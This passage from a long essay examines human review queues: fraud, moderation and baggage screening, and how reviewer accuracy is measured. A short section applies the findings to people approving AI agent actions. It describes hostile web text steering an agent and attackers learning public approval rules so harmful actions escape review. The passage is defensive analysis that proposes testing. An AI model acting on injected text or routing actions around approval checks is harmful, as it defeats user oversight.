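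Some of the misses are accidental responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets more often largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in harder searches that resembled baggage screening, people still missed many rare targets. A developer who approves a command by accident may not be able to correct it, because the command can finish running before they notice the mistake.

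Rarity raises the miss rate most when bad items make up less than a few percent of the queue and take effort to spot. The approval rate is then especially bad at showing the increase. If 1% of items are bad and reviewers go from missing 7% of them to missing 30%, the approval rate rises by only 0.23 percentage points.

### People stretch a category when examples run out

People can also do the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to stay consistent. People also saw more faces as threatening when threatening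 faces became rare, and rejected more research proposals as unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare.

In a review queue, this would push up the false refusal rate and hold down the approval rate. Suppose the share of bad orders falls from 15% to 5% and the analyst still catches 60% of them. If the analyst keeps refusing 10% of good orders, the approval rate should rise from 82.5% to 87.5%. If the analyst starts refusing about 15% of good orders, it stays near 82.5%. An approval rate like the one in the merchant surveys could therefore hold steady while analysts wrongly refuse more and more customers.

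Which of the two effects occurs appears to depend on feedback. Wenyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran the dot task with and without it in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. As blue dots became rare, people grew more reluctant to call dots blue if they learned after each one whether they were right. Without feedback, they called more dots blue.

That result suggests that widening should be strongest among reviewers who judge borderline cases and seldom hear whether they were right, such as content moderators. Users approving agent actions also get little reliable feedback, but widening may not make them more suspicious over time. Refusing a command interrupts their own work, whereas calling a purple dot blue had no consequences for participants. Users also get crude feedback when the agent carries on and nothing visibly breaks, so they come to believe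 that approving was fine, whether or not it was.

### Repetition dulls attention

Habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps recurring, is a separate problem from the rarity of bad items because it depends on how many similar items a person has already seen. Someone who answers 100 identical-looking prompts a day should become more habituated than someone who answers ten, even if the share of dangerous prompts is the same for both.

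In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Cristian Bravo-Lillo, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up box repeatedly, then changed a line of text inside it. People who had seen the box many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it only a few times. A permission prompt is also a familiar box with a line of text that differs each time, but its users expect the command to vary, while people in the experiment had no particular reason to expect new text.

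The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues tracked people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, phone users heeded warnings about the permissions apps requested less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance lost less of their effect.

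Even so, people don't ignore every familiar warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections but only 23% of warnings about malicious software. Frequent false alarms may explain the difference, since connection warnings often appear on harmless sites. But the warnings also differed in wording and design, and Firefox users clicked past only a third of connection warnings.

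Habituation should dominate when prompts are frequent, similar and almost always harmless. Fraud analysts are probably less exposed to it than developers, because they spend close to a minute on each order and may have to compare several facts before they can answer.

### Better software changes what people see

An approval rate can also change a lot while reviewers behave exactly as before. Of the shop's 150 reviewed orders, 30 were fraudulent, and the analyst refused 18 of those along with 12 good orders. Suppose a better model then automatically refuses 15 of the most obvious frauds, all of which the analyst would have caught.

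The analyst now sees 135 orders and refuses 15, three fraudulent and 12 good. The approval rate rises from 80% to 89%, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The analyst looks much worse by either measure, but the shop stops as much fraud as before and pays for fewer reviews.

If the model instead learns to approve 60 obviously good orders, the analyst still refuses 30 orders but now reviews only 90. The approval rate falls to 67%, and the catch rate stays at 60%. Allow-rules should lower the approval rate for agent actions in the same way. A user who refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts has an approval rate of 97%. If new rules remove 800 prompts that the user would always have approved, the rate drops to 85%, even though the user is no more careful than before.

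A change in the mix of cases is the first explanation to check when the approval rate jumps on the day someone changes a model, a threshold or a rule. Rarity and habituation change how reviewers behave, so their effects should appear more gradually. Differences in the mix also make it hard to compare teams, since each team's software filters out different cases before review.

### The mistake that comes back to the reviewer

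Reviewers try harder to avoid mistakes that have consequences for them. In *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona varied how often a target appeared and how much people earned for finding it. People found fewer targets when they were rare, as in Wolfe's experiments, but larger rewards for finding them restored performance. The rare-target effect therefore comes partly from how people choose to direct their effort, which better incentives can change.

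A reviewer's penalties can differ greatly from the company's losses, because a chargeback can be traced to the analyst who approved the order, while a wrongly refused customer often leaves no record. This should make analysts refuse too many orders, and their employers may not notice. Datos Insights' *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (2024) surveyed 200 US and UK merchants, of whom 53% believed their rate of wrongly declined orders was below 1%. Datos Insights calculated from the merchants' own data that 34% were below that level. Of the merchants, 12% thought their rate was 3% or more, but the calculated rate was above 3% for 44%. These figures include refusals by software as well as by people.

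The penalties are reversed for someone running an agent. Refusing a harmless command wastes time immediately, while approving a harmful one usually does no damage that the user can see right away. Even if the eventual damage is far larger, the user learns dozens of times a day that refusing is a nuisance.

Penalties are likely to matter most in ambiguous cases, where a reviewer could defend either answer. They also help explain why a fraud team that grows careless could start refusing nearly anything odd, while careless developers could start approving it.

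### Approval rates over a shift or a career

Fraud and moderation teams could settle much of this by publishing refusal rates by hour of the shift or month of employment, but they have published almost none. The merchant surveys average over whole companies, and the fraud experiments used the same three analysts, so neither shows how an individual reviewer changes with time in the job.

Medicine has better data. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Sian Taylor-Phillips, David Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 experts who had examined the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Laboratory research would predict more missed cancers over a session, because cancer is rare in routine screening.

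In review-queue terms, the experts' approval rate rose during a session while their catch rate held steady. This is the strongest evidence against treating a rising approval rate as a sign of fatigue, and a reason for caution about applying laboratory results to real work. But the experts were highly trained, were looking for one serious disease, and knew that a missed cancer could later come to light. Someone clicking through prompts in the middle of another task has much less reason to stay alert.

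Approval rates can drift during a session because the mix of cases changes. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 Israeli parole rulings and found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, with a recovery after each break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied that the order was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come last. At least some of the decline that looked like fatigue therefore came from the change in cases. Developers who approve more commands late in a session may likewise be seeing safer commands by then.

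### What should happen to permission prompts

Most of these forces push approval rates for agent actions up. Harmful commands are rare, prompts look alike, and refusing a command immediately holds up the user's work. We can therefore expect approval rates for individual actions to settle close to 100%, and users to catch a smaller share of harmful actions as they answer more prompts.

The first half of the prediction, that approval rates will rise with experience, is more likely to hold, but it would prove little on its own. New users refuse some harmless commands because they don't recognise them, and this should happen less as they gain experience. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the false refusal rate drops from 2.9% to 0.5%, the approval rate rises from 97% to between 99.4% and 99.5%, whether the user catches 90% of harmful commands or 10%.

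The second half can be tested only with commands that somebody knows to be harmful. A fair test would compare how users respond to similar harmful commands early and late in a long run of prompts. It would hold the share of harmful commands constant, so that the effect of habituation isn't confused with the effect of rarity. It should also keep the allow-rules fixed, since every new rule changes which commands the user sees.

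If users behave like the mammogram readers, their approval rate will rise while their catch rate stays level, so the second half of the prediction will be wrong. The first half will be wrong as well if they behave like the people who judged dots without feedback, because they will refuse more harmless commands over time. The mammogram pattern seems more plausible for experienced developers who know their project well, because they can learn to recognise safe commands quickly without losing their ability to spot a strange one.

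## How fraudsters and abusers exploit review queues

Fraudsters choose what they submit, but the predictions so far treat harmful items as if they arrived at random. A fraudster whose order is refused can change it and try again. Court filings and company papers also describe people who stayed just below known limits, submitted far more than reviewers could read, bribed reviewers or filed false complaints about rivals.

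### Staying below the limit

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard monitor how often customers dispute a merchant's charges. A merchant account that passes a threshold faces closer monitoring, fines or closure. Until April 2025, Visa's threshold was at least 100 disputes in a month, making up more than 1% of transactions (0.9% in some years). These figures come from the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against the payment company Nuvei.

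The complaint concerns Reimage, which allegedly used fake virus warnings to sell technical support. Between 2017 and 2023, Nuvei and a company it later bought processed about 400,000 Reimage sales worth more than $30 million. Reimage's dispute rate was above 1% in 57 months between January 2018 and December 2022. According to the FTC, Nuvei hid this by spreading the sales over several merchant accounts, a practice called load balancing. When an employee worried about taking on Reimage, the manager in charge of risk answered that the company would "split their traffic with more banks".

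Splitting works because the networks count disputes by account. Suppose a merchant has 240 disputes on 8,000 sales, a rate of 3%. If the sales and disputes are divided evenly among three accounts, each account has 80 disputes. The rate is still 3%, but no account reaches 100 disputes.

Companies can also manipulate the share of their sales that customers dispute. *Chargebacks911 Settlement Highlights FTC and AG Scrutiny of Chargeback Mitigation Practices*, a summary of another case by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes an allegation that Chargebacks911 helped clients run many tiny transactions, which lowered that share by raising the total number of sales.

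Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle, and no court has tested the FTC's allegations, according to Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening*. In a statement quoted by Payments Dive, Nuvei said the case covered five former merchant accounts that made up less than 0.011% of its transaction volume.

Fraudsters can also keep amounts too small to attract a person's attention. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced 18 arrests over fake online subscriptions that took at least €300 million. The suspects allegedly kept monthly charges below €50 to avoid making cardholders suspicious. The fraud involved 19 million accounts, so the average loss was about €16 per account.

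### Using up reviewers' time

The reviewer in the earlier queue example could judge 180 items an hour and was busy 90% of the time. Another 18 items an hour would fill the reviewer's remaining time. An attacker can often create items much more cheaply than a company can review them.

There is little public evidence of people deliberately flooding review queues. The uploads that led YouTube to suspend human review in 2019 had that effect, whether or not the uploaders intended it. Microsoft's records give a better idea of how many items a fraudster can produce. Nanduri and colleagues describe one who used 753 accounts and 591 cards or other means of payment. Microsoft's manual reviews cost $3 to $20 each, so reviewing each account once would have cost about $2,300 to $15,100.

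Free trials of Microsoft's cloud service attracted many fraudsters. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of fraudulent sign-ups that its software blocked rose by more than 300,000. That increase alone exceeded the 240,000 manual reviews that remained after Microsoft cut its queue in the part of its online sales that the paper covers. Microsoft would have needed a much larger team to check each sign-up by hand.

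Harmless extra items also make bad ones rarer in the queue, and so easier to miss.

### Bribed and deceived reviewers

According to the charges described in *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, 2020), a group of consultants to independent Amazon sellers began bribing Amazon staff no later than 2017. They bribed at least ten employees and contractors. In return for more than $100,000, these employees and contractors reinstated suspended sellers and products, including dietary supplements with safety complaints and electronics flagged as flammable. The staff also approved some appeals they had helped write.

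The reinstated sellers and products then brought in more than $100 million in sales. The bribes came to about a tenth of a cent per dollar of sales, though the bribe and sales totals are both minimums, and sales are not profit. According to the prosecutors' memo quoted in EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme*, two consultants discussed paying $6,000 to restore an account, and the employee restored it.

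Honest reviewers can be fooled too. One of the consultants, Kristen Leccese, forged suppliers' documents to get permission to sell restricted products, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). A reviewer who checks such a document against Amazon's rules may follow the procedure correctly and still approve the wrong seller. To catch the forgery, the reviewer needs information from someone other than the applicant, such as the supplier.

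By September 2023, courts had sentenced the five US-based defendants, three of them to between 10 and 20 months in prison. The sixth defendant, a former support worker in India who had taken bribes and then recruited former colleagues, was still a fugitive.

### False reports about innocent people

Members of the same group also used Amazon's enforcement against competing sellers. They made false complaints and posted sham negative reviews, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023). Bribed staff suspended some competitors' accounts. They also leaked details of Amazon's algorithms, which helped the consultants flood product pages with fake reviews. The $100 million figure covers sales by reinstated merchants, not competitors' losses.

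A false report puts an innocent person's post or account in front of a reviewer, who may make a mistake. Facebook's system created a separate review task for each user who reported the same post. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly removing an acceptable post, and reviewers made mistakes independently, seven reviews would give a 52% chance of at least one wrongful removal. Real mistakes are less independent, because the same ambiguous wording can mislead several reviewers. A platform can remove much of this risk by combining reports about the same post and reopening a decision only when somebody provides new evidence.

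Some customers receive their goods and then falsely dispute the payment as fraud. In Visa's 2026 survey, 64% of merchants said this kind of abuse had increased over the past year, and the average cost of resolving each case passed $80 for the first time. Merchants attributed the increase mainly to customers who had learned to "game the system" and to growth in their own sales. These are merchants' opinions, and some of the disputes they call abuse may be genuine.

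### Attackers get answers sooner

A fraudster usually learns quickly whether an order went through, while the merchant may wait a long time to learn whether it was fraudulent. Tax and colleagues say that investigations take minutes to days, and that outside reports of fraud, such as those from card issuers, take days to weeks. Suppose a fraudster finds a type of order that gets through and places ten a day at $100 each. If the first chargeback arrives after 30 days, the merchant has already approved $30,000 of fraud.

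Fraudsters can use refusals to find that type of order. If the only rule were a spending limit somewhere between $0 and $1,000, ten attempts could locate it to within a dollar, because each answer can halve the remaining range. Real systems are harder to map, since models like Microsoft's use more than 1,000 facts about each transaction, but a fraudster needs to find only one combination that works.

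According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters shift from methods that fail to methods that work, and sometimes retry old methods to see whether the merchant still catches them. They also say that researchers have little insight into how fraudsters adapt, so this behavior is poorly measured even though fraud teams are familiar with it.

False disputes make the merchant's side of the feedback loop worse, because a model trained on them starts to rate legitimate orders as risky.

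### How Microsoft models what happens next

Microsoft built its fraud system to handle changing attacks and evidence that arrives slowly. Nanduri and colleagues explain that a new kind of fraud is too rare in a year of orders for a model to learn it well, but a model trained only on recent weeks becomes worse at detecting older kinds. Microsoft therefore uses two models in sequence. A long-term model learns from at least a year of orders with confirmed outcomes. A short-term model then adjusts the first model's score using recent orders, including some whose outcome is not yet certain.

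The system then estimates the profit from each decision. Here m is the profit on a good order, c is the cost of the goods and k is the cost of a review:

- Approve: P(bank accepts, order good) × m − P(bank accepts, order bad) × c
- Review: P(bank accepts, reviewer approves, order good) × m − P(bank accepts, reviewer approves, order bad) × c − P(bank accepts) × k
- Refuse: 0

The bank's decision comes before the review, so Microsoft doesn't pay to review orders that the bank has already declined. A review is also worth less when another check already stops some of the same fraud. For the example shop's order with a 15% chance of fraud, where m is $20, c is $100 and k is $3, review beats automatic approval by $4.30 if no bank is involved. If the bank accepts 95% of good orders and 60% of bad ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, the advantage shrinks to about $1.09.

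Approving fraud also costs a merchant later sales, because banks become warier of merchants that send them a lot of it. At Microsoft, a rise of one percentage point in the chargeback rate was associated with a fall of about 15 points in the share of spending that banks accepted. On $1 million of orders, a rise of 0.1 points would mean $1,000 more in chargebacks and $15,000 less in accepted sales. At a 20% profit margin, the lost sales would mean $3,000 less profit, three times the cost of the extra chargebacks. The estimate comes from one company's history, and other changes may explain part of the relationship.

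Microsoft counts an order as fraudulent when a reviewer refuses it for fraud, and then trains its models on those decisions, so a reviewer's mistakes can affect later automatic decisions. Refusing almost all fraud creates another problem, because it leaves few confirmed cases for the models to learn from.

Between 2016 and 2018, Microsoft cut manual reviews by 56%, from 550,000 to 240,000, while its sales grew. However, the paper also gives the reduction as 70%.

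### Countermeasures and their effects

**Linking related cases** has the most direct evidence. Microsoft's software connects transactions that share an account, email address, device, card or similar detail, and raises the risk score of new orders connected to known fraud. The fraudster with 753 accounts caused $60,000 in losses before these links helped to prevent another $300,000. Microsoft chose to publish this one example, but it shows how a few confirmed frauds can reveal many others. Tax and colleagues recommend grouping such cases into one investigation, which saves time and gives the investigator more context. However, people who share a device or an address with a fraudster can come under suspicion too.

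Linking accounts also counters load balancing, because a network that adds up disputes across all of a merchant's accounts has a clearer view of them than one that checks each account separately. The FTC order against Nuvei bans load balancing and requires closer investigation of clients with high dispute rates. The order is too recent for its effect to be known.

**Random selection for review** means that a person may check any item, whatever its score. Suppose a company reviews 1% of the orders that score below its threshold, and its analysts catch 60% of the fraud they see. Each fraudulent order then has a 0.6% chance of being caught. The chance that at least one is caught rises to about 6% for a fraudster who places ten orders and about 95% for one who places 500. Random review is therefore a weak defence against a single large fraud but a much better one against many small frauds, provided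 that one discovery leads investigators to the rest. Tax and colleagues discuss occasional investigations of uncertain cases but don't measure whether they deter anyone.

**Limits per account** restrict the damage even when reviewers notice nothing. In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that accepted cash at any hour, credited it instantly and let depositors stay anonymous. By May 2017 the machines were taking about A$1.7 billion a month. The bank had evidence by mid-2015 that criminals were laundering millions through them, but it kept relying on alerts. It agreed to pay A$700 million in a legal settlement, which is attached to its *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) and is the source of these facts.

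In 2016 Commonwealth Bank of Australia rated the remaining risk as low, noting that its monitoring was producing reports of suspicious deposits. Those reports showed that the bank was catching some laundering, but not how much it missed. In April 2018 it capped deposits through its deposit ATMs at A$10,000 a day for each account, according to its *Further controls at CBA deposit ATMs* (2018). The bank has not published any measurement of the cap's effect. The cap still allows A$3.65 million a year through one account, and criminals can open more accounts, so it works best alongside linking related accounts.

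**Separation of duties** would have addressed a weakness at Amazon, where staff could approve appeals they had helped to write. If 10 of 1,000 reviewers take bribes and software assigns appeals at random, a bribing seller has a 1% chance of reaching one of them. Requiring two randomly chosen reviewers to agree cuts the chance that both are corrupt to about one in 11,000, but roughly doubles the cost of review. The protection fails if the seller can keep resubmitting the appeal until it reaches two corrupt reviewers, or if the people who run the process are corrupt. Those arrested in the subscription case included executives and compliance officers at payment companies.

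**Withholding the reasons for refusal** makes a threshold harder to find. One consultant in the Amazon case made 33 payments totalling $18,650 for confidential information about sellers' accounts, which suggests that inside information was valuable. But an attacker still learns from a bare refusal that the attempt failed, and an honest person can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires online platforms to explain removals and suspensions, with an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. The exception makes sense because bulk posters can learn the most from repeated explanations and have the weakest claim to them.

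### What carries over to agents

The tactic of staying below the review limit carries over most directly to agent approvals. Hostile text that an agent reads, for example on a web page, can influence what the agent does and what it asks its user to approve. The default approval rules of popular agents are public, and anyone can install a copy and see which actions trigger a prompt. An attacker can therefore learn the rules without sending the victim anything, whereas a fraudster usually has to test a shop's threshold with real orders.

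Users who approve agent actions can also be deceived, like the Amazon reviewer with a forged document, because the agent's description of an action may rest on false information that somebody planted. Bribery matters less when users are protecting their own files, but it could matter in a company where an employee approves actions on shared systems.

Flooding is milder with an agent because the agent waits for each answer, but a long run of prompts can still make the user less attentive or lead them to set a broad allow-rule. False reporting has no close equivalent in Manual mode because strangers cannot submit a user's actions for review.

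Fraud review and human approval of agent actions are also beginning to overlap. In Visa's survey, 19% of merchants said they had a plan and systems in place to accept payments made by AI agents. If hostile text misleads a customer's agent into buying something, the order may arrive with the customer's real card, address and account history. A fraud analyst would see little wrong with it, and the customer's own approval might be the last useful check.

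This suggests that a fixed, visible approval rule will protect users less against a deliberate attacker than against accidents. If a rule sends 90% of accidental harmful actions to the user, and the user catches 60% of those, review stops 54% of the accidents. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid review altogether by choosing actions like the 10% that the rule misses, so protection against attackers depends on the rule's weakest point rather than its average performance.

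A company could measure the difference in an isolated test system by comparing the share of harmful actions stopped in three sets: accidents taken from agents' past work, attacks by testers who have not seen the approval rule, and attacks by testers who have. The share should be lowest for the testers who know the rule. If it isn't, the rule may have no weak point that they can reach. This is most likely when the rule restricts what an agent can do instead of how a command is worded. For example, testers who know that a sandbox has no network access still can't use the network from inside it.

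## How a queue measures its own mistakes

A company needs to know which actions were harmful to calculate what share of them a review step stops. Testers know this in an isolated test because they chose the actions, but in a working queue the reviewers' decisions hide much of the evidence, so the company has to collect it deliberately.

### Outcomes that never happen

A refused card order can't produce a chargeback, and nobody examines a payment that a bank's software doesn't flag, so nobody learns whether either was fraudulent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a known true outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in medical testing,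 child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

The analyst at the invented shop approved 120 of the 150 orders under review and refused 30. Chargebacks eventually reveal that 12 of the approved orders were fraudulent, but nothing reveals how many of the refused orders were. If all 30 were fraudulent, the analyst caught 30 of 42 frauds, or 71%. If none were, the analyst caught no fraud. The true catch rate was 60%, but the shop's records are consistent with any rate from 0% to 71%.

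A moderation platform can keep a copy of a removed post and review it again, but nobody looks at most of the posts it never flagged. A developer who approves agent actions may have trouble detecting both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, because a refused command never runs and an approved one can do damage that nobody traces back to it.

A company can try to use similar approved orders to estimate how refused orders would have turned out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under two assumptions. The decision must not depend on relevant information missing from the record, and every kind of item must have some chance of approval. An analyst who refuses an order because the customer sounded wrong on the phone breaks the first assumption. A rule that refuses every order of a certain kind breaks the second, because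 it leaves no approved orders to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw. Because of these problems, the company usually needs new evidence.

### Letting some refusals through

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the payments company Stripe ran into this problem. Stripe trained a fraud model and used it to block payments. A year later it trained another in the same way on newer data, and the new model did much worse. Manapat did not think that changes in fraudsters' tactics could explain such a large drop. The new model could not learn from the payments the old one had blocked during the year.

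Stripe let through a small random sample of the payments its model would have blocked and checked which ones cardholders disputed. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe releases 5% of them, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20 that the model would have blocked, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual. The model would therefore catch about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%, and block about 20,000 good ones.

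A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company would lose money and learn little by releasing it. It is better to make release less likely as the score rises. In Manapat's examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release, one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, and one that scores 100 has perhaps one chance in 1,000 or 10,000. Each released payment counts as one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. A risk team might allow $10,000 a month in fraud losses from these releases and spend most of it near the threshold. The team can also use the same records to estimate what would happen if the threshold moved from 50 to 62.

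Stripe's first estimates with this method varied widely because one payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so payments aren't independent. The company therefore has to release or block a whole checkout session together.

Even with a low error rate, many refusals can be wrong. In Stripe's *How we built it*, the engineer Ryan Drapeau says that around one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures cover the same payments, a million payments include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that Stripe blocks. Even if Stripe caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

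A shop could test its analysts' refusals in the same way, by releasing a random sample of the orders they refuse. Suppose the invented shop's analysts refuse 10,000 orders a year, 40% of them wrongly, and the shop releases 5% at random. From those 500 orders, it could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about four percentage points. About 300 of the orders would be fraudulent and cost $30,000, while the other 200 would prevent $4,000 in lost sales. The shop could then combine these results with the chargebacks on approved orders to estimate both the catch rate and the false refusal rate.

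Few other queues can measure their mistakes this way. A platform can't republish suspected child abuse images to see what happens, and a developer shouldn't run a suspicious command on a real database, though testing it on a disposable copy might work.

### Reviewing decisions again

Most moderation teams have to rely on second opinions. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* sorts mistakes into four types. A false positive is action against an acceptable post, and a false negative is a failure to act against a bad one. In a wrong selection, the reviewer was right to act but chose the wrong penalty or cited the wrong rule. In a technical error, the reviewer decided correctly on the information available, but missing information or a software fault produced the wrong result. An error rate that includes all four can rise even when reviewers remove exactly the right posts, for example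 if they start citing the wrong rule.

Operators usually check a queue by having a colleague or a specialist team review a random sample of its decisions, much as auditors did with the alerts that Coinbase's contractors had cleared. This works well when bad items are common, but when they are rare, the sample has to be very large to include enough of them.

| Share of items that are bad | Items to re-review to include about 30 bad ones | Time at 20 seconds each |
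|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 50 minutes |
| 1% | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.001% | 3,000,000 | 16,700 hours |

Even 30 bad items give only a rough estimate. If the original reviewer caught 18, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. A team can sample risky items more heavily, but only if it can already tell which items are risky.

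Auditors also miss bad items, often the same ones that reviewers miss. Suppose 15 of the 30 bad items are obvious and everyone catches them, while each person catches only a fifth of the other 15. The reviewer and the auditor will each catch 18. On average, the reviewer will have caught 15.6 of the 18 that the auditor finds, so the measured catch rate will be 87% when the true rate is 60%.

A cheaper measure is consistency, which TSPA describes as how often ordinary reviewers disagree about the same item. It can reveal vague rules or uneven training. But two people who each approve 97% of items at random will agree 94% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

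kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random reviewers have a kappa of zero. If they agreed 97% of the time, kappa would be about 0.48. A high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

Agreement between reviewers also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated X-ray images of bags. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 on how cluttered a bag was but only 0.04 on whether an object looked distorted. Very few screeners reported any distortion, which partly explains the low score.

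### Below the threshold, and after an appeal

Re-reviewing decisions leaves out items that never reached a person. Below-threshold testing covers some of them, but its result depends on how far below the threshold the company tests, as it did at U.S. Bank. Suppose 1,000 items score just below the threshold and 8% of them are bad, while 9,000 score even lower and 0.5% of those are bad. The queue misses 80 bad items in the upper group and 45 in the lower one. Testing only the upper group would overlook the 45, and applying its 8% rate to all 10,000 items would give 800 bad items instead of 125. The lower group is harder to measure because a sample of 200 from it would contain no bad items more than a third of the time.

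Platforms can also estimate how common violations are by reviewing a sample of everything users post. TSPA calls this a "premium metric" because skilled reviewers spend their time on posts that mostly need no action.

Appeals provide evidence of mistakes with little extra work, since the platform has to judge them anyway. They reveal some wrongful removals, especially ones that users care about, but far fewer missed violations, because people don't appeal decisions in their own favour. A reversal may not mean that anyone made a mistake. For example, a platform can be right to suspend a hacked account and to restore it once the owner regains control.

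### Planting known bad items

When bad items are rare, the simplest way to measure the catch rate is to add known bad items to the queue. TSPA calls this reverse quality sampling, in which a quality team sends cases with known answers through the normal review process. In a queue where one item in 1,000 is bad, 30,000 ordinary items contain only as many bad ones as a test set of 30.

Reviewers can get a perfect score on a small test and still miss a substantial share of bad items. If they miss a share m of bad items, the chance that they catch all of n seeded bad items is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Zero misses in 30 seeded items therefore puts the miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, and zero misses in 300 puts it below about 1%.

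Airports have tested baggage screeners like this since before 2001. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, it removes the fake and the screener checks the bag again.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added threats to 2.9% of bags. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. On average, each screener needed 125 tests in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison between screeners, and 481 for 0.9,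 the ideal when a low score has consequences. By the last half-year, most screeners were scoring so well that 0.9 would have taken 728 tests each, more than anyone had.

The scores did measure a real skill. Buser and colleagues compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. But overall, the screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected images, so a score of 90% on projected images doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real threats.

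Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. The screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* judged 34% of the images artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto a bag. Screeners who see the same images repeatedly may also learn to recognise them. Scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

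Seeded items also change the queue. People miss more of what they seldom see, so screeners who meet a fake threat about once every 35 bags are probably more alert than they would be otherwise. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it means the score measures how screeners perform with seeded items in the queue. A screener who learns that a suspicious object isn't one of the system's fakes may also wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

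A test with only bad items can't measure false refusals, so a reviewer who refuses everything gets full marks. Adding known good items fixes this. The company can then estimate prevalence from the refusal rate a, the catch rate r and the false refusal rate f:

prevalence = (a − f) / (r − f)

In the invented shop, the formula gives (20% − 10%) / (60% − 10%), or 20%, which is correct. It is not useful when bad items are very rare. If one item in 1,000 is bad and reviewers catch 60% of them, those catches add only 0.06 percentage points to the refusal rate, less than the likely error in measuring f.

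### How tests lose their value

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also has staff at each airport covertly test their own screeners. *TSA Covert Testing*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated these tests in 2015. TSA then sent outside teams to run the same tests as local staff. At passenger checkpoints, the outside teams recorded lower detection rates than local staff in all three half-year periods GAO examined, though the two groups' results for checked baggage were close.

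GAO's auditors saw some of the reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Meanwhile, TSA had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office every quarter. A separate TSA inspection team tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after one round, before word of the test spreads.

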